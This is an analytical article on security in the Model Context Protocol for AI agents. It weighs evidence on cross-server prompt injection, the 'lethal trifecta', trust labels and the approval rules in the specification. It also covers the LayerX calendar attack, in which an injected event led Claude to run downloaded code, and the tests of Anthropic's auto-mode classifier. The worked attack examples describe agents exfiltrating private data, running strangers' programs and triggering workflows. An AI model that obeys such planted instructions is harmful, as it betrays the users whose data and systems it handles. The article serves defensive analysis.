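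The claim that adding servers adds risk has better support. When Maloyan and Namiot put one of an agent's servers under the attacker's control, the attack success rate rose from 47.8% with a single server to 78.3% with five. A strict ban on passing data between servers cut the success rate of attacks that spread between them from 61.3% to 8.7%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. When the user was asked to approve each transfer, 31.7% of these attacks succeeded and the agents completed 87.4% of tasks, assuming that users read the requests carefully.

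### Who could close the gap?

Willison notes that vendors quickly fixed almost all of the earlier cases on his list, usually by blocking the route the data took out. They could do this because each controlled the whole product. He thinks vendors can do nothing to protect users who combine tools themselves.

GitHub's server was unusual in supplying all three capabilities. GitHub can break the chain on the server side with lockdown mode and read-only mode, so Invariant overstated the case when it wrote that GitHub could not fix the problem alone. But on its own, GitHub can't fix it without removing functions people want, or protect users from chains that run through other servers. For example, if the hostile instruction arrives by email and the agent can also send email, a GitHub server in lockdown and read-only mode will still supply the private code.

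The maker of the client is better placed, because the client handles every call in the session. But the client needs labels showing which results are private and which came from strangers, and the servers are in the best position to supply them. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* (2026) describes a system in which GitHub's server labels text from a public repository "untrusted" and text from a private one "private". The client keeps track of the labels as the agent works. Once the agent has read both kinds of text, a fixed rule stops it from posting in public, whether or not the model notices the attack. In the Pacman case, the agent could have read the issue and the private files, but the client would have blocked the pull request. Tasks that involve only public or only private repositories would run as before.

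This labeling system is the most promising remedy because it blocks the dangerous combination and leaves each capability available on its own. It is experimental, and users have to enable it in both GitHub's server and GitHub's command-line agent. The agent's built-in rules cover only some of the GitHub tools and no other MCP servers. Microsoft owns GitHub, so one company could change both the client and the server. Extending the system to thousands of independent servers would require their developers to adopt the labels, or someone else to write labeling rules for them. Willison's premise therefore holds for a vendor acting alone, but not for cooperating clients and servers.

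### Harm without exfiltration

The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent without all three capabilities can still do damage. In an April 2025 post, Willison described a simpler dangerous combination, an agent that reads untrusted text and has tools that act on the user's behalf. An attacker could inject an instruction telling such an agent to delete files or run a program, without needing to receive anything from it.

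For example, GitHub's server has an optional tool that starts a project's automated workflows, which may test the software or publish a new version. An attacker could plant an issue that tells the agent to start one at the wrong time. Limiting the token to that repository would not prevent this if the token included permission to run workflows. Invariant's rule would not prevent it either, because the agent works in only one repository. Secret scanning would find no credential to block. Read-only mode would prevent the attack by removing the tool.

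A user who checks only for the trifecta could therefore conclude that an agent with no access to private data is safe, even though it can still do damage. Microsoft's broader rule of thumb is to assume that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything its user could ask it to do.

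## What Anthropic and the protocol's maintainers changed, and what they declined to change

If an agent may be following an attacker's instructions, somebody has to check its calls. The MCP specification gives this job to the user.

### The human-approval rule

According to the Model Context Protocol specification, "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason, and MUST marks a requirement. In April 2025 Willison asked developers to treat this SHOULD as a MUST. The specification also recommends that clients show users a call's arguments before sending it, to prevent data exfiltration.

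The maintainers never made that change. The same sentence appears in the November 2025 edition of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and in the July 2026 edition. In July they did turn another recommendation into a requirement, so a server may now ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from the client. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the release candidate, explains that this keeps prompts from appearing "out of nowhere".

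A MUST for human approval would have been hard to enforce. The server receives the same message whether or not a person approved the call, so testing the protocol's messages can't show whether a client asked for approval. A standard also can't make users read the approval dialog. A strict requirement would also have prohibited agents that work with nobody present.

### Labels that servers write about themselves

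The protocol gives clients some help in deciding when to ask. A server can attach tool annotations to its tools, and four of these bear on risk:

| Annotation | What it tells the client | Assumption if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool only reads | It can change things |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something | They can |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating a call is safe | It is not |
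| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside systems or people | It does |

These annotations arrived in the revision of March 26, 2025, six days before Invariant's notification, so they were not a response to it. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, reviews how they have worked. Clients mostly use them to decide when to show a confirmation dialog, for instance skipping it for a read-only tool and showing it before a deletion. Many servers supply no annotations, and although the defaults for missing annotations are cautious, some clients don't apply them strictly.

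The weakness of annotations is that each server writes its own. When the maintainers first discussed them, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but lets each client decide which servers to trust. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

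Spahr-Summers's doubt rules out relying on the labels to stop tool poisoning, because an attacker who writes a malicious description can also label the tool read-only. A client that relies on that label may skip the dialog that could have exposed the attack. The doubt matters less for an attack like the Pacman one, where the server wasn't malicious. Accurate labels could have helped there, but none of the four marks a tool as reading private data, and `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish between reading strangers' text and sending data out. A version of the blog post dated three days earlier (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a proposed `egressHint` that would mark tools able to send data out.

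### Approval after reading untrusted text

Hungerford and colleagues discuss Willison's lethal trifecta and conclude that a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can use in the same session. They quote a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggested that once untrusted content has entered a session, the client should either block any action that could send data out or ask the user first.

Suppose a salesperson asks an agent to go through the morning's emails and update the customer records. The agent opens the firm's confidential price list, and the client records that the session now contains private data. The agent then opens an email from outside the firm, and the client marks the session as tainted. The email contains an instruction to send the price list to another address, and the agent calls the email tool to do so. Because that tool is labeled as able to send data out, the client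 stops the call and asks the salesperson for approval, even if the salesperson had set the tool to run without it.

SEP-1913, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would label individual tool results. Labels on tools alone would be too coarse, because the same tool may return an email from a colleague or from a stranger. Under the proposal, a session's sensitivity can rise but never fall.

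This is safe but could be tedious. If the salesperson answers ten customers, the client may prompt them ten times, and they may have stopped reading the prompts by the eleventh, which is for the attacker's request. The rule would work better if the client could also distinguish familiar recipients from unfamiliar ones. It would still depend on honest and complete labels, and Hungerford and colleagues advise anyone who needs a guarantee against exfiltration to use network controls or a sandbox.

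### Five proposals and a long queue

In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or closely related features were open. SEP-1913 and a broader set of labels for governance and user interfaces were drafts. The other three, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, were at an earlier stage.

The July revision included none of the five proposals. In late November, the Model Context Protocol's index of proposals listed only accepted or final ones, and still none of the five was among them. Their absence does not mean that the maintainers rejected them, because the project closes a proposal as dormant if it has no sponsor after 180 days, and its author can revive it by finding one.

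Anthropic cannot settle the matter alone because it gave the protocol to a foundation. Under the Model Context Protocol guidelines, a proposal normally needs a working group's sponsorship, a working prototype, and votes from more than half of the Core Maintainers, who include Den Delimarsky of Anthropic and Nick Cooper of OpenAI. An interest group handles the annotation proposals, but the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* limits it to making recommendations. To get its ideas adopted, it must persuade a working group or start one.

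The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, last updated on August 22, does not list work on trust labels, and proposals outside its five priority areas face "a longer queue and a higher bar for justification". The only annotations it lists concern the intended audience and priority of content, and the maintainers are considering dropping those if they prove useless.

So the maintainers have postponed the labels rather than refused them. Still, it is surprising that SEP-1913 is not on the roadmap, since it came out of gaps that GitHub and OpenAI hit when running MCP in production, and the project's own blog explains the danger clearly.

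### The July 2026 revision: checks on identity

The security changes of July 2026 dealt almost entirely with checking who is connecting. They did little to help a client judge what a piece of text is meant to make the model do, which a protocol can also do. The Model Context Protocol blog acknowledges that most of the last cycle's security work consisted of authorization improvements.

The main change addresses a mix-up attack. A client connected to a dozen services may have to use a dozen authorization servers, the login systems that issue access credentials. An attacker who makes the client attribute a response to the wrong server may obtain access meant for another. As Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* points out, this doesn't require breaking encryption. Clients must now check the issuer's name whenever a response includes it, and must not reuse one authorization server's credentials with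 another.

These changes are improvements, but they would not have stopped Invariant's attacks, in which every connection and credential was genuine. The Model Context Protocol changelog contains no rule requiring clients to pin tool descriptions or ask for approval again when a description changes. A server's set of tools must not vary between connections, but it may change over time, so rug pulls are still possible.

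The revision does reduce the routes to the model in one way, by deprecating sampling, which lets a server ask the client's model to generate text. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that these server-to-client requests complicated trust boundaries. Sampling will still work for at least a year.

There is a case for putting identity checks first. MCP launched without an authorization framework, and *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) shows that every later revision introduced or extended one. It also cites a comparison between guidance from the US National Security Agency and a list of ten MCP risks by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice. Only two of the ten risks come from text that an agent reads. That count is a poor measure of harm, since one common attack can do more damage than eight rare ones. But an attacker who finds a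 server open to everyone doesn't need to trick a model, and a scan in April 2026 found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet. The maintainers could also borrow most of their identity checks from existing web standards, while prompt injection has no standard fix.

Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision creates new openings for injection. The protocol used to track a session in a part of the message the model didn't see. Now a server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping cart, gives the model an identifier called a handle to pass back with later calls. Kale warns that injected text could plant a handle or get the model to reveal one, and that whoever holds a handle can use it as a credential.

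The headline is too strong for servers that follow the specification's advice. The specification describes a handle as "a name, not a capability", and advises servers that require a login to check the caller's permission on every call. A stolen handle would then be useless to someone without that permission. On a server without a login, anyone who has the handle can use it, and the specification recommends only that such handles be hard to guess and expire. Its advice on handles is explicitly non-binding. Kale's remedy is also to check handles on every request, so the disagreement is mostly about whether developers will do this without a rule.

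Kale's second concern is MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers show interactive pages inside the client. An attacker might store a malicious script in one of these pages. The page runs in a sandbox, and any action it requests goes through the same consent process as an ordinary tool call. Kale accepts that the sandbox prevents a full takeover but considers the client a dangerous place for a hostile script because the client is so close to source code and other servers.

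### The calendar attack and the local-server dispute

In February 2026 the security firm LayerX reported in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that a calendar event could take over a computer running Claude Desktop. The attack used extensions, which are MCP servers that users install with one click. One read Google Calendar and another could run commands on the computer. The event contained plain instructions to download code and run it. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", and Claude ran the code. Because the extensions work outside any sandbox, the code had the user's full privileges.

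LayerX rated the vulnerability 10 out of 10 for severity and reported that Anthropic had decided not to fix it at that time. It suggested that Anthropic declined because a fix would mean limiting the model's autonomy or redesigning how connectors trust each other, and companies often resist such changes. LayerX advised against using MCP connectors at all on systems where security matters.

The severity score doesn't reflect that the user must already have given Claude a powerful tool by installing an extension that can run commands. LayerX writes that no confirmation prompt appeared, although Claude Desktop normally asks before each call. It doesn't explain the difference, but the tester may have chosen to always allow the tools.

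Even so, LayerX has the stronger argument about consent. A person who asks for help with a calendar has not agreed to run a stranger's program, and Anthropic distributes these extensions through its own marketplace. The taint rule described above would catch this attack if it covered commands as well as outgoing data. The client would detect that the agent had read an event from outside and would require the user's approval before running anything.

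In April 2026 OX Security reported a flaw in the way clients start local servers. The client runs a command on the user's computer to start the server, then exchanges messages with it through a channel called STDIO. Anyone else who can choose that command can run whatever they like on the computer. Kale cites OX Security's estimate that the design put as many as 200,000 servers at risk.

It is debatable whether this is a flaw in the protocol, since starting a local program requires running a command. The question is who must make sure the command is safe. The November 2025 revision had already given clients part of that duty by requiring them to display the exact command, according to Auth0, a maker of login software. This protects a user who reads and understands the command, but does little for someone who pastes in a configuration from a website without knowing what the command does.

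The maintainers have kept the design, and the July revision still supports STDIO. Their roadmap would run ordinary web traffic over the same channel while preserving what the maintainers call the security guarantees of a separate process. Client makers and the companies that deploy MCP therefore remain responsible for controlling which commands run and isolating the programs they start.

### Replacing the dialog with a classifier

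Anthropic made its largest change in its own product, Claude Code. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have run by default in auto mode, which no longer asks the user for permission before each MCP call. Instead, a separate automated classifier reviews tool calls and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Other checks scan tool results for planted instructions and warn the model about them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

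Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

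The comparison may be unfair to users, because the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. But the gap is very large, and adding the testers' review to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

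Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test how well models resist prompt injection. The firm wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attempts succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable Auto-review mode, though OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test.

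In this test, Trajectory Labs gave every model the same browser controls as a set of MCP tools, so hostile content could reach the model through tool results, as it did in the GitHub attack. Anthropic doesn't mention any test with a malicious server or a poisoned tool description.

The perfect score is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. With all permission checks switched off, attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, so the models were already resisting nearly all of them. Trajectory Labs had also tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models it tested. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

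Apollo Research ran a better test of the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so ordinary use should produce fewer misses. The results still show that the classifier lets some harmful actions through when the model is already misbehaving.

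Auto mode has another gap that matters for MCP. It applies a user's permission rules before the classifier, except for rules broad enough to allow any code to run. If a user has allowed a tool that posts publicly to run without approval, its calls will presumably skip the classifier.

Willison (2026), who had wanted human approval to be mandatory, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve each action. But he points out that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also describes an attack that he doesn't think any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before testing the code, which is an ordinary request, and the helper steals the data. Willison would rather find a practical way to run agents without access to data or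 tools that could cause harm.
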